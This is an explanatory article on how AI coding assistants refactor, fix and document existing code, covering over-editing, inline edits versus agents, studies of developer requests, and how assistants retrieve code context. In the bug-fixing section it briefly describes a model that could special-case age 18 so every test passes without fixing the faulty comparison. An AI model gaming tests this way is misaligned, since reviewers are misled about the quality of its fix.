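# Changing existing code by natural-language request: refactoring, bug fixing and documentation in AI coding assistants

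## What is a prompted code edit, and how does it differ from writing new code?

A prompted code edit is a change that an AI model makes to existing code in response to a request in ordinary language. A developer selects a few lines, types "simplify this" or "fix this", and gets back an altered version to accept or reject. Most of these edits happen inside an integrated development environment (IDE), a program that combines a code editor, a debugger and tools for running and testing software in one window. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is a common example.

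The model is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and code to predict how a piece of text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, usually counting its own answer. Large projects do not fit, so the assistant has to choose what to send. Everything it sends with the request (code, the selection, error messages, the project's written rules) is the context.

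The project is normally kept in a repository, which stores its files and their change history. Developers read a change as a diff, a list of the lines removed and added between two versions. A patch is a set of changes to one or more files that they can apply as a unit. To find out whether a patch has broken anything, they run the test suite, a collection of small programs that call the code with known inputs and check the results.

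Researchers also use test suites to compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The usual score on a coding benchmark is pass@1, the percentage of problems a model solves with one attempt at each, as judged by tests. When each task is set in a whole repository, this score is called the resolve rate. Many of these tasks are based on a change that a human developer made to a real project, known as the task's reference patch.

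### What an edit has to preserve

A prompted edit takes a request *r*, a file *F*, a selection *s* (a stretch of *F*, possibly empty), a cursor position *c* and, optionally, project context *K*, such as other files or an error message. It produces a new version of the code, *F′*. For larger tasks, *F* stands for a whole repository.

Now treat the code as something that turns each input *x* into a result *F(x)*, where "result" covers everything an outsider could observe, including error messages and saved files. The request marks out a set *R* of inputs for which the result should change. A good edit then meets three conditions:

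- For every *x* in *R*, *F′(x)* is what the request asks for.
- For every *x* outside *R*, *F′(x)* = *F(x)*.
- The diff between *F* and *F′* contains only changes that serve the request.

A new, free-standing function only has to do what the request asks, whatever its variable names or layout. An edit must also preserve existing behaviour, because other code depends on it, and change no more than the request needs, because people know their way around the code. Changing more than that is called over-editing. It affects reviewers most, because a two-line fix buried in a forty-line diff takes much longer to check than a two-line diff. The extra changes may also conflict with a colleague's unfinished work on the same lines. Tests are a poor way to detect over-editing, since a function rewritten from top to bottom can pass exactly the same tests as one with a single character changed. Pass@1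 measures only whether tests pass, so it misses over-editing too. Tests are a little better at detecting broken behaviour, but only behaviour that somebody thought to test.

A beginner's exercise in Microsoft's VS Code documentation page *Inline chat and Quick Chat* shows the difference. It starts with a one-line function, `greet`, which returns "Hello, Ada!" for the name Ada. The learner asks the model to trim spaces from both ends of the name and to use "Guest" if nothing is left, then adds, "Keep the greeting format and change only this function." Here *R* consists of names with stray spaces at either end, plus the empty name. After accepting the edit, the learner runs four calls. Three use inputs from *R*, and the fourth, `greet('Ada')`, checks that the function still returns the right answer for a name it already handled correctly.

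In everyday use, a request may be only a word or two long and have no such third line, so the model has to infer *R* from the code.

### Refactoring, bug fixing and documentation

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing its observable behaviour, so *R* is empty. IDEs have long had rule-based commands for some of it, such as renaming a variable everywhere at once; a language model takes vaguer instructions. Given this Python function and the request "simplify this":

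```python
def average(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total = total + v
    return total / len(values)
```

a model might return:

```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The edit succeeds if the new version gives the same result as the old one for every list and is easier to read or change. Since version 3.12, Python's built-in `sum` has added decimal fractions more accurately than a plain loop, so even in this small example the two versions differ in the last digits for a list of ten 0.1s. Most developers wouldn't mind, but the difference might matter to someone whose program compares the average with a stored value.

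In bug fixing, *R* is the set of inputs on which the code now does the wrong thing. Suppose a program is meant to admit anyone aged 18 or over, and a user reports that it turns eighteen-year-olds away. The fix, as a diff:

```diff
 def is_adult(age):
-    return age > 18
+    return age >= 18
```

With ages in whole years, *R* contains only 18. The edit succeeds if 18 now gives `True` and every other age gives the same result as before. Instead of fixing the faulty comparison, a model could add a line that returns `True` when the age equals 18. This would pass every test, but the extra line would confuse the next person to read the function.

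In a documentation request, the user asks for text that explains the code: a comment, a docstring (Python's term for a description at the top of a function), or a separate guide for the project.

```diff
 def is_adult(age):
+    """Return True if age is 18 or over."""
     return age >= 18
```

For documentation, *R* is empty again, and the check is simpler than for refactoring because the executable lines should not change. The difficult part is the text, which has to be true and give readers something they need. If the model had written "if age is over 18", the description would be false, but no test would fail. GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, has a dedicated command for documentation requests. According to Microsoft's *Review GitHub Copilot's "explain" and "document" features*, a developer can type `/doc`, with or without further instructions, or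 pick a "Generate Docs" action for selected code, and then accept or reject the text in the editor.

Real requests do not always fall within these boundaries. "Clean this up" could mean only refactoring the code, or refactoring it and fixing whatever looks wrong, and the set *R* is different for each reading.

### Four ways of asking

Autocomplete guesses what the developer wants without being given a request. As the developer types, the tool proposes how the line or block might continue. In VS Code it also proposes the developer's likely next edit, according to Microsoft's *Build with AI in VS Code*, so autocomplete can now change existing code as well.

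An inline edit is a prompted edit to selected code, which the developer requests in a small box inside the editor. VS Code shows the result as a diff in the file, with buttons to keep or undo it, and Microsoft recommends the feature for quick, targeted changes to code already on the screen. The selection distinguishes an edit from a request for new code. According to Cursor's *Inline Edit*, a 2025 help page for an IDE designed around AI, the model changed the selected code, or wrote new code at the cursor if nothing was selected. The model outputs its change in an edit format, such as a whole file or a search-and-replace block, and an apply step turns that output into new file contents.

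In chat, the developer converses with the model in a panel beside the code. In the simplest form, the files don't change until the developer acts on the model's answer. Cursor still has a read-only chat mode, called Ask, for questions about how code works.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It can search the project, read and edit files and run commands, and it stops when it judges the task done. Microsoft's *Understand AI agents* gives the example of adding validation to a web form. The agent finds the form, reads the related code and tests, and checks how the project already handles validation. It then edits the form, adds or changes tests, and runs them. If any fail, it diagnoses the failure, makes another change and tries again. The harness is the program around the model that supplies the tools, runs the commands and feeds back the results. Different harnesses can offer the same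 model different tools, so an agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness.

Inline edits and agents have nearly opposite strengths for changing existing code. Zed's *Inline Assistant* describes a clear example of an inline edit, in which the Zed editor sends the selection, or the current line, to a model and replaces it with the response. Nothing outside the selection can change, but the edit may still break code elsewhere that calls the selected function, and the model can't run anything to check during this single exchange. In Microsoft's `greet` exercise, the learner runs the four checks. An agent can run the test suite and repair what it broke, but it can also rewrite any file it has permission to touch.

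Wording alone does not remove that risk. Microsoft warns that a request to "explain without making changes" guides the model but does not change its tools or permissions. The same presumably holds for "change only this function". Developers also review an agent's edits later. According to Cursor's *Agent mode*, edits take effect as the agent works, and the developer then reads the diff, rejects unwanted changes, or restores the files to an earlier checkpoint.

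### From completion to agents

GitHub announced Copilot in June 2021 as a technical preview that used an OpenAI model to complete code. In March 2023, Microsoft (2023) showed an early version of requests inside the editor. The developer selected a list of users, pressed a keyboard shortcut and asked Copilot to split the username field into a first and a last name, then viewed the result as an inline diff. The VS Code team had doubted that anyone needed another chat window, but it came to favor this design because the developer stays in the code and the output is only code. In October 2024, Copilot gained the ability to edit several files from one request. The developer still had to list the files, but the requests could be broad. One of the examples from GitHub (2024) was to replace a project's testing library with another.

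Agents took over finding the files. Copilot gained an agent mode in February 2025 that ran commands on the developer's own machine, and a cloud version in May 2025 that worked unattended and returned a draft for review. In April 2026, Microsoft began letting developers start cloud agents from Visual Studio, its older IDE. Microsoft's *Visual Studio April Update* (2026) also introduced a Debugger Agent that checks a fix against the program's behaviour as it runs. In May, Microsoft added a preview of an Agents window to the stable release of VS Code, which GitHub (2026) described as "focused on completing tasks rather than editing code".

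SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited by the news site Verdict. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November but kept its agent harness, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* for the technology site Engadget. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had already used the name Grok Build, in *Introducing Grok Build*, for a separate coding agent that runs in a terminal, the text window for typing commands. Of the two names, only Cursor, which the editor's earlier documentation uses, distinguishes the editor from the terminal agent.

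As of late 2026, VS Code offers the widest range of AI editing features. Microsoft lists suggestions while typing, inline chat for a focused edit, a Chat view where an agent works beside the open code, and the Agents window for tasks across several projects. Developers can choose among the Copilot, Anthropic Claude and OpenAI Codex agent harnesses, and Microsoft will remove an older built-in harness in February 2027, according to its *Choose an agent harness*. Zed has an inline assistant and a separate agent panel.

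Some code editors are moving away from inline editing. In VS Code, if a file already belongs to an active chat session, the inline shortcut by default sends the request to that session instead of opening the small inline box. Cursor has dropped inline edit altogether. Its shortcut, Cmd+K on a Mac or Ctrl+K elsewhere, now passes the selected lines to Cursor's agent, so even a request to simplify three lines goes to a program that can search the codebase, edit other files and run commands.

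## What do developers ask for, and what do their requests leave out?

Developers can ask a coding assistant for anything they can put into words, but common jobs often have a shortcut, either a menu action or a slash command such as `/fix` typed into the chat box. GitHub's *chat cheat sheet* covers Copilot's slash commands in VS Code, Visual Studio, Xcode and JetBrains IDEs. The table combines these commands with the menu actions in the VS Code documentation on AI "smart actions".

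| Task | Shortcut | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Explain code | `/explain` | All four |
| Fix an error | `/fix` | All four |
| Write tests | `/tests` | All four |
| Repair a failing test | `/fixTestFailure` | VS Code |
| Document code | `/doc` | Visual Studio, Xcode |
| Rename something | Suggestions in the rename box | VS Code |
| Make code faster | `/optimize` | Visual Studio |
| Simplify code | `/simplify` | Xcode |
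| Extract lines into a new function | None: free text | |
| Convert data from one type to another | None: free text | |
| Move from an old library interface to a new one | None: free text | |

GitHub lists only the most common commands for most of these editors, so others may exist. JetBrains also has its own assistant. According to JetBrains' *About AI Assistant*, it explains code, looks for problems, generates documentation and unit tests, and helps with refactoring.

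The shortcuts that every editor has are for jobs that need little explanation. A compiler error, for instance, comes with a line number and an error message. Restructuring leaves more to decide, since a developer could split a long function in a dozen places, and developers request most of these changes in free text. Renaming is an exception because the model only has to suggest a name, which the editor's rule-based rename command then applies.

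Even to fix a bug, developers need to write a free-text request when there is no error message. According to the Visual Studio Code documentation, the Fix action is for problems that a compiler or similar tool has reported. If the program runs but gives the wrong result, the developer should describe in chat how to reproduce the problem and what should happen instead.

### What developers type

For *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 74,998 messages that 899 developers had sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The developers used a tool that saves chat histories next to the code, and they had published both. A language model labeled the messages by purpose, sometimes giving one message several labels.

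Of the messages, 5.86% asked for something new. Requests to adjust existing or half-finished code made up 24.84%, and reports that something was broken made up 24.00%. In 7.21%, the developer told the assistant that its code ran but did not do what the developer wanted. Documentation requests made up 6.85%, though much of that was for planning and progress files rather than descriptions of code. Bare commands such as "fix it" made up 0.74%, but the logs do not reliably record clicks in the editor, so one-click fixes may be more common than that.

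In this sample, developers therefore asked the assistant to change code much more often than to write it from scratch. However, the assistant had written much of that code earlier in the conversation, and 67.3% of the repositories had a single contributor, so the figures may not apply to large company projects.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected more than 229,000 prompts to coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code. The most common specific purpose was understanding existing code (18.2%). Writing new code and debugging each accounted for 12.1%, and refactoring for less.

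Tang and colleagues found that 33.77% of developers' messages had 50 characters or fewer. Some, such as "Nope, still gray.", make sense only to someone who has seen the previous exchange. Developers described symptoms ("table doesn't update until I refresh") more often than they pasted error logs, and they rarely named the cause in the code. *Between the Commits* (2026) applied the same categories to a single project that a command-line agent had written. The developer on that project did not habitually report symptoms, and far fewer messages corrected a misunderstanding. With only one project, it is hard to know whether the agent or the developer made the difference.

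### Google's Transform Code study

In a chat, the developer can add missing details in the next message, but an inline edit usually has to work from a single sentence. Google's *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of such requests, examined Transform Code, the inline-edit feature of the company's internal IDE. Requests typically contain about 15 words or fewer.

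The logs ran from 27 January to 23 February 2025. The researchers kept only the more active half of users, those who had used the feature at least 24 times that month, because newcomers sometimes try it out with messages like "hi". They counted an action as a developer's reaction to an edit only if it happened in the same part of the code within ten minutes.

| Next action | After rejecting an edit | After accepting an edit |
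|---|---|---|
| Typing | 33.5% | 28.7% |
| Deleting | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Sending a new request | 24.3% | 11.9% |
| Pasting | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Cutting | 3.1% | 5.1% |

Developers most often went back to typing the code themselves after rejecting an edit, and most often deleted something after accepting one. The deletions suggest that many were trimming the edit they had just accepted, although some may have moved on to the next task.

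Nam and colleagues found that roughly 7% of about 100,000 requests repeated the developer's previous request word for word, within ten minutes and on nearly the same lines. In rare cases, a developer did this up to 13 times. They also report a figure of 20%, based on about 108,000 pairs of consecutive requests that were already close together in time and place, of which about 22,000 were identical. This share is higher because one-off requests count towards the 100,000 but cannot form a pair.

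The researchers also read about 130 pairs of requests by hand. Around half concerned two different jobs, such as "rename this" followed by "add null check". When the job was the same, developers barely changed their wording. Repeating a request can help, because a model's answer often varies between attempts, but it gives the model no new information. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers weigh the effort of writing a better prompt against the likely benefit. For a three-line edit, typing the change by hand may well be quicker.

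### What the failed requests left out

To work out what a request lacked, the researchers needed to know what the developer had wanted. In 52 cases, dissatisfied developers had submitted their own corrected version. For another 107, the researchers took requests that developers had repeated, looked at the same code 30 minutes later, and checked by hand that the changes matched the request. They then removed requests for documentation alone or for simple renaming, because it was hard to tell why the developer had been dissatisfied. That left 72 failed requests to analyse and 33 for a later test.

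For each of the 72 requests, Google's Gemini model received the request, the code, the failed edit and the edit the developer wanted, and suggested what the request had left out. Three researchers then sorted the gaps into five kinds, using these suggestions and, where necessary, the code. A request could have up to two kinds of gap.

| Missing information | Requests, out of 72 | Example | What the request left out |
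|---|---|---|---|
| Specifics, such as a name, value or type | 28 | "fill result vector" | The type of the vector |
| Plan, meaning which of several methods to use | 28 | "replace with read -r-p" | That the script should read the user's answers straight into its variables |
| Intent | 12 | "make it simpler" | That the conditional logic should work as before |
| Codebase context | 11 | "add [library]" | The library's path and the build rule that needs it |
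| Location or scope | 6 | "surround values with #" | That every function call in the selected lines needed wrapping |

In five of the 72 cases, the researchers thought the request was fine as it stood.

The table counts only failed requests, so it shows what developers tend to omit when an edit goes wrong, but not how likely an omission is to cause a failure. A request like "fill result vector" may succeed most of the time, when the obvious type is the right one.

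### "Simplify this"

One developer selected a loop and typed "simplify this". With clearer variable names, the code was:

```python
kept = []
for entry in old_hosts:
    name = NAME_RE.search(entry).group(1)
    ip = IP_RE.search(entry).group(1)
    if name not in new_names and ip not in new_ips:
        kept.append(entry)
```

The loop goes through a list of hosts, which are computers on a network. For each entry it extracts a name and an IP address (the computer's numerical address), using two search patterns. It keeps the entry if neither the name nor the address appears in the new lists. Transform Code returned:

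```python
kept = []
for entry in old_hosts:
    if (entry not in new_names and
            IP_RE.search(entry).group(1) not in new_ips):
        kept.append(entry)
```

The edited loop is one line shorter, but it searches the list of names for the whole entry instead of just the name. If an entry reads "web1 10.0.0.5", the new names include "web1", and the address is not in the other list, the original loop drops the entry. The edited loop finds no match for "web1 10.0.0.5" among the names, so it keeps the entry.

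The developer had wanted a list comprehension, Python's one-expression form for building a list:

```python
kept = [entry for entry in old_hosts
        if NAME_RE.search(entry).group(1) not in new_names
        and IP_RE.search(entry).group(1) not in new_ips]
```

Even this version differs from the original in one rare case, when a host in the new list has no address. The original loop would crash, but this version would skip the host because it stops checking an entry as soon as it finds the name in the list.

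According to Nam and colleagues, the request left out both the intent (more concise code) and the plan (a list comprehension). The rewritten request that produced the right edit was "Replace the loop with a more concise list comprehension for better readability." It does not mention keeping the program's behaviour unchanged. Most programmers would take that for granted in both requests, so the developer had no particular reason to spell out the condition that the model's first edit broke.

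### How much can better wording fix?

The rewritten request came from AutoPrompter, a tool that Nam and colleagues built to fill such gaps automatically. It is a language model instructed to improve other people's prompts. It receives the developer's request, the surrounding code, the selected lines and the edit the developer rejected, but not the edit the developer wanted. It checks the request for the five kinds of missing information and tries to infer each missing detail from the code. For every gap it can fill, it writes a new version of the request in under 50 words. For example, it rewrites "Pass this in as an argument" to name the variable and the function. If the code doesn't contain enough information, AutoPrompter should prompt the developer for more.

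Transform Code then ran the new requests for the 33 test cases, and nine of them (27%) produced the edit the developer had wanted. The original requests had all failed, so 27% is the share of failures that AutoPrompter fixed, and the overall success rate would rise by less. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 44%. The 27% was the best result from three ways of choosing among the rewritten requests, and came from picking the one whose edit differed most from the rejected edit. When AutoPrompter made the choice itself, the success rate was 17%. The test set contained no requests that had already worked, so it is unclear how often AutoPrompter would make a working request fail.

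To estimate the most that rewording could achieve, the researchers had also shown a language model the wanted edit, asked it to write a better request, and given that request to Transform Code. This worked in 43 of the 72 cases (60%). The corresponding limit for the 33 test cases was 37%, so AutoPrompter came fairly close to the best that rewording could do there. Both limits are generous, because a model that has seen the answer can put most of it in the request.

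In the other 29 of the 72 cases, even a request written with the answer in view did not produce the expected edit. Some changes, such as adding dozens of imports with no clear pattern, were hard to describe in a short sentence. In other cases, the model couldn't make the edit. In a few, the researchers preferred Transform Code's version to the expected one but still had to count it as a failure.

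AutoPrompter's successes are another reason not to put all the blame on the developer. It worked only from the code, the request and the fact that the first edit had been unwelcome. When it succeeded, the missing details could often be inferred from the code, and a better model might have inferred them from the original request. In another failed edit, a developer typed "Use ?:" to shorten a piece of code, meaning the C++ operator that chooses between two values. The model added the characters "?:" to a comment more than 100 lines away. A longer request might have prevented this, but most human colleagues would have understood the short one.

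### What a missing detail costs

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared what happens when the same request comes with and without a particular detail, a comparison that Google's sample of failures does not allow. The study began with 718 opening requests from the logs of Baumann and colleagues, and found that 88% stated only the problem, with at most incidental details such as a link. Only 7% of the tasks in two widely used benchmarks were that sparse, because those tasks come from bug reports and feature requests written on GitHub.

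The researchers then took 381 of the benchmark tasks and wrote several versions of each request, changing only the information or the style. The code, tests and reference patch stayed the same. Seven models attempted the tasks as agents in a simple harness. With realistic requests, the resolve rate fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, with a larger drop for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7 points).

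Most of the loss on bug fixes came from leaving out how the program should behave. In tests with four of the models, removing that description lowered performance by 8.0 points on average. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, removing details such as the operating system, or writing in a casual style made no consistent difference. For new features, the most useful extra information was the reason for the request, which made a difference of 3.4 points.

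A request like "this crashes on empty input, fix it" identifies the input that causes the failure but leaves open whether the program should return an empty result, use a default value or show an error message. Omitting the expected result lowers measured performance, perhaps partly because benchmark tests accept only one behaviour and an agent that picks another sensible one fails. In ordinary use, the developer would notice and send a correction. Still, adding a few words about the expected result seems to be a better use of the developer's time than writing a full bug report.

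Fuller bug reports won't prevent most failures, though. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest of the seven models, fixed 59.4% of the bugs with the original reports and 48.1% with only the problem statement. It therefore failed on about 52% of the bugs with the problem statement alone, and the full reports would have prevented only about a fifth of those failures. Kim and colleagues did not test the leading models of the time, which may be better at inferring what a developer wants, or may lose just as much accuracy without the full report.

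### Editing a summary instead of writing an instruction

If developers won't write longer requests, the tool could write a first draft for them. Tang, Smith and colleagues tried this in *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (2025), with an editor plugin that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The developer selects some code and the plugin describes it in one to three sentences. The developer then edits the description to say what the code should do, and the model changes the code to match. In one task, the description was of a small neural network whose second layer used the sigmoid formula. The developer could switch to another formula just by replacing the word "sigmoid" with "tanh". The plugin also had an ordinary box for direct instructions.

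Fifteen developers, ten of them graduate students, used the plugin on three short projects and could choose direct instructions or summaries at any point. They wrote direct instructions 63.2% of the time. The success rate was 84.2% on subtasks where they used only instructions, 93.0% where they used only summaries, and 80.0% where they used both.

Those figures are weak evidence that summaries work better. The developers chose the method themselves, so the subtasks in each group may have differed in difficulty, and those who were already stuck probably switched methods more often. The percentages are also consistent with a total of only 135 subtasks, which would make the comparison 40 successes out of 43 against 48 out of 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

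The developers said direct instructions were easier to write, and they preferred them for urgent or simple changes and for code they knew well. They turned to summaries when the code was unfamiliar or when they would have to maintain it later, and they rated summaries higher for understanding the code. But the summaries took time to read, and their wording changed each time the plugin generated one, which made repeated edits harder to follow.

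Some participants also thought that summaries protected the rest of the code. One said that leaving most of the text alone "helps constrain the LLM from modifying unintended areas". Unedited sentences do state what should stay the same, which a short instruction usually leaves out. But participants as a group did not rate summaries higher for control, and every task involved changing what the program did or how it looked. The method fits refactoring less well. If a summary describes only what the code does, a developer who wants to simplify the code without changing its behaviour has nothing to edit.

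## How does the assistant choose which code to show the model?

A model can use only its training and what is in the prompt, the full text the assistant sends it. The selected lines may be enough for renaming a variable inside one function, but changing what a function returns may also require code from files the developer hasn't opened. The assistant builds part of the prompt by fixed rules and finds the rest by searching the project.

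### What goes into the prompt

VS Code builds a new prompt each time it calls the model, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents* lists seven parts:

1. System instructions, in which the editor's makers tell the model how to behave. In mid-2025, one block of these for Copilot's agent began "You are a highly sophisticated automated coding agent", as the developer Simon Willison found in the source code.
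2. Customizations, including project rule files, where developers write down things like naming conventions and test commands.
3. The developer's request.
4. The conversation so far.
5. Implicit context, such as the open file or the selected code.
6. Explicit references, meaning files, functions, error messages or terminal output that the developer attaches.
7. Tool outputs, which an agent collects when it searches the project, reads a file or runs a command.

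The developer can attach messages from a compiler or a linter (a program that flags likely mistakes), or an agent can run the program itself. Some assistants also add context automatically, but VS Code's Agents window has this implicit context off by default, so a request like "simplify this" is unclear there unless the developer attaches the code. An inline edit usually also needs some of the text around the selection so that the model can match its names and style.

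All of this has to fit a token budget, which is the context window minus the space the model needs for its answer. Microsoft's prompt library for Copilot Chat gives each part of the prompt a priority number and removes the lowest-priority parts first. According to the library's page on the JavaScript package registry npm, Microsoft wrote it because its older prompts couldn't adapt to models with different context windows. In VS Code's guide to the library, the built-in instructions have the highest priority, followed by the developer's request at 90. File contents have priority 70 and get whatever space is left after the instructions, request and history. If the budget is 8,000 tokens and those three use 5,000, a 4,000-token file loses a quarter of its text.

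Copilot shortens the history of a long chat by summarizing older messages and keeping recent work word for word, according to alexop.dev's *How VS Code Copilot Chat Compacts Your Conversation*, which traces the process through the source code. The summary can leave out details, including early instructions such as "don't change the public functions." VS Code advises developers to put lasting instructions in a rule file.

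### A request that affects other files

Suppose a developer selects this function in `users.py` and types "return None instead of raising an error":

```python
def find_user(email):
    for user in load_users():
        if user.email == email:
            return user
    raise UserNotFound(email)
```

Two other files call it. The first is `login.py`:

```python
def log_in(email):
    try:
        user = find_user(email)
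    except UserNotFound:
        return "No account with that address"
    return start_session(user)
```

The second is `billing.py`:

```python
def send_invoice(email, amount):
    user = find_user(email)
    charge(user.card, amount)
```

If an inline edit gives the model only `users.py`, the model will probably replace the last line of `find_user` with `return None`, as the developer asked. But `log_in` relies on the error. For an unknown address, its `except` branch no longer runs, so it tries to start a session for `None` instead of showing the message. `send_invoice`, which used to stop with an error that named the missing address, now stops one line later with an error about `None` having no `card`.

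Compiler and linter messages wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the code still works at the time of the request. To do better, the assistant has to find the callers before the model writes its edit.

### Text search

Text search looks for an exact string or pattern. Programmers often call it grep, after a long-established command. Most commercial assistants, including Claude Code, start this way, according to *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026): the model tries a keyword, reads the matches and searches again. The method needs no preparation and works on half-finished code. In the example project, a search for `find_user` might return:

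```text
users.py:12:    def find_user(email):
login.py:1:     from users import UserNotFound, find_user
login.py:6:     user = find_user(email)
billing.py:2:   from users import find_user
billing.py:9:   user = find_user(email)
importer.py:31: # find_user is too slow for bulk imports
```

The matches include both callers and an irrelevant comment. One stray match does little harm when the name is as distinctive as `find_user`, but a search for a function called `html` or `stream` would match hundreds of unrelated lines. In Copilot, every match enters the context even if the agent never opens the file, according to VS Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace*.

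Text search also depends on knowing the right word. Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search* gives the example of a file called `middleware/session.ts` that handles authentication without using the word "authentication".

### An index of embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, "fetch user credentials" and "get authentication token" share no words but have similar embeddings (Microsoft, 2025).

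To build an index, Cursor splits the project into chunks such as functions and classes and stores an embedding of each. When the agent searches, Cursor embeds the query and looks for the chunks with the closest embeddings. A common measure of closeness between a query embedding *q* and a chunk embedding *c* is the cosine of the angle between them, *q · c* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. Cursor updates its index every five minutes, so a search can miss very recent edits.

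This kind of search, called semantic search, is good for questions like "where do we handle failed payments?" It works less well for the `find_user` request, because callers don't have to resemble the function they call. `send_invoice` is about charging cards, and a search for "look up a user by email" could easily rank a dozen lookup functions above it.

Adding semantic search to an agent that already has grep mostly produces small measured gains. Cursor reports 12.5% higher accuracy than with grep alone, but that test measured answers to questions about a codebase. In Cursor's test with real users, developers kept 2.6% more of the agent's code in projects of at least 1,000 files, according to AI Engineer (2026). GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that tasks took 2% less time, with no change in quality.

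Training may explain part of this. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), an untrained small model was 17.0 points better at finding the right files with semantic search than with grep. After the researchers trained it separately with each tool, the gap was 3.8 points. Cursor's staff gave a similar explanation in the forum thread *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, where a user had noticed that the agent never used the index. The staff replied that the agent now relied mainly on grep and reading files, especially with newer models tuned for that kind of search.

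### A language server

A language server is a program that analyses a project in the background and gives the editor information about it, such as which lines use a given function. It keeps a symbol graph, a network that links each named function, class or variable to its definition and its uses. A search for references to `find_user` would return the imports and calls in `login.py` and `billing.py` but not the comment. The server can also track a function that another file has imported under a different name.

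Xu (2026), *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, compared the two kinds of search on `requests`, a widely used Python library. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had tools for reading and editing files, plus either grep or a language server. In the table, precision is the share of the calls listed by the agent that were real, and recall is the share of the real calls that it listed.

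| Task | Measure | grep | Language server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the files to change for a reported issue | Success | 100% | 100% |
| List every call to a function | Precision | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| List every call to a function | Recall | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Rename a function used in several files | Success | 100% | 67%, or 83% if the server also returned the nearby lines |

The tests were small, with five or six items per task and two or three runs of each. The advantage in precision depended on naming. Grep's precision fell to 0.51 in a web framework with functions called `html` and `stream`, but it was already perfect in a project with distinctive names.

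Grep's win on renames is less clear than it looks in the table. When nearby lines were included, the language server's only remaining failure was a comment that still used the old name, which misleads readers but doesn't break the code.

The recall figures matter more for the `find_user` request than for a rename. With either tool, the agent listed only about two-thirds of the real calls, yet with grep it completed every rename. One likely reason is that an unfinished rename leaves the old name in the code, so another search will find it. After a change to the return value, searching for the name can't separate callers that handle `None` from those that don't, because both contain `find_user(`.

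A language server can also return wrong results without warning. In Xu's tests, one server returned a single reference to a function, its own definition, until the harness had opened all the source files, after which it returned 14. An agent that trusted the first result would conclude that nothing else used the function.

Some assistants use a simpler structure, such as the repository map in the open-source assistant Aider. The map lists the project's functions and classes, with the most-referenced ones first, and is cut to fit a token budget. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) compared a map of this kind with keyword search and several embedding models. For 58 real changes, each method received the edit to one file and had to rank the other files it affected. The best embedding model placed 71% of those files in its top 20, ahead of the repository map and keyword search. When the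 methods instead received the output of a failing test, the map placed 84% of the faulty files in its top 20, compared with 51% for the same embedding model.

So embeddings can find affected files better than the `find_user` example suggests. But 20 files is a lot to read. The median relevant file in the benchmark had 515 lines, so 20 files of that length would total about 10,000 lines.

### An agent that searches as it goes

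An agent can combine these methods and choose each search based on the results of the last. In VS Code's example of how Copilot might handle "add error handling to the payment service", the agent uses semantic search to find the payment code, then grep to see how the project handles errors elsewhere. It traces the callers with a tool that uses the language server, looks for related tests and configuration files by name, and reads the relevant files before editing them.

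For the `find_user` request, one text search and two file reads would be enough. The table compares a typical inline prompt with the context an agent would have when it starts editing.

| Part of the prompt | Inline edit | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Rewrite the selected code | Work through the task with these tools |
| Request | "return None instead of raising an error" | The same |
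| Selection | `find_user` | `find_user` |
| Surrounding text | The rest of `users.py` | The rest of `users.py` |
| Compiler and linter messages | None | None |
| Search results | None | Six matches for `find_user` |
| Other files | None | `login.py` and `billing.py` |

With the second prompt, the model can infer that `log_in` should check for `None` and still show its message. It can also detect that the request doesn't specify what `send_invoice` should do without a user, a problem the developer may not have considered.

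The agent has to decide to look, though, and it may look in the wrong place. According to VS Code, the search isn't guaranteed to find every relevant file, and developers shouldn't expect a reliable answer to "how many times is this function invoked?" Qin and Xie examined how agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 handled 287 tasks taken from code changes, review comments and test failures. In 27% to 35% of the tasks, the agent never opened any of the files it needed.

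Searching also takes time. Cognition, a coding-tool company, often saw agents in its own products spend more than 60% of their first turn finding context (*Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*).

The model seems to matter more than the search tool. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), agents changed exactly the right set of files in 3% to 30% of tasks, depending on the model, and switching the search tool made far less difference. The less successful agents tended to settle on a wrong file early and keep editing it.

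### Does more context help?

For *ContextBench* (2026), experienced developers marked the code needed to solve each of 1,136 real issues. For 500 of these issues, the researchers compared the code that agents read with the code the developers had marked. All four models ran in the same simple harness, which searches with ordinary shell commands.

| Model | Share of the needed lines it read | Share of the lines it read that were needed | Resolve rate |
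|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 30% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 40% | 49% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 53% | 36.4% |

The two models that read more of the needed code solved more issues, even though most of what they read was irrelevant. This suggests that missing code does more harm than extra code, but the comparison covers only four models, all from 2025, and they differ in many other ways.

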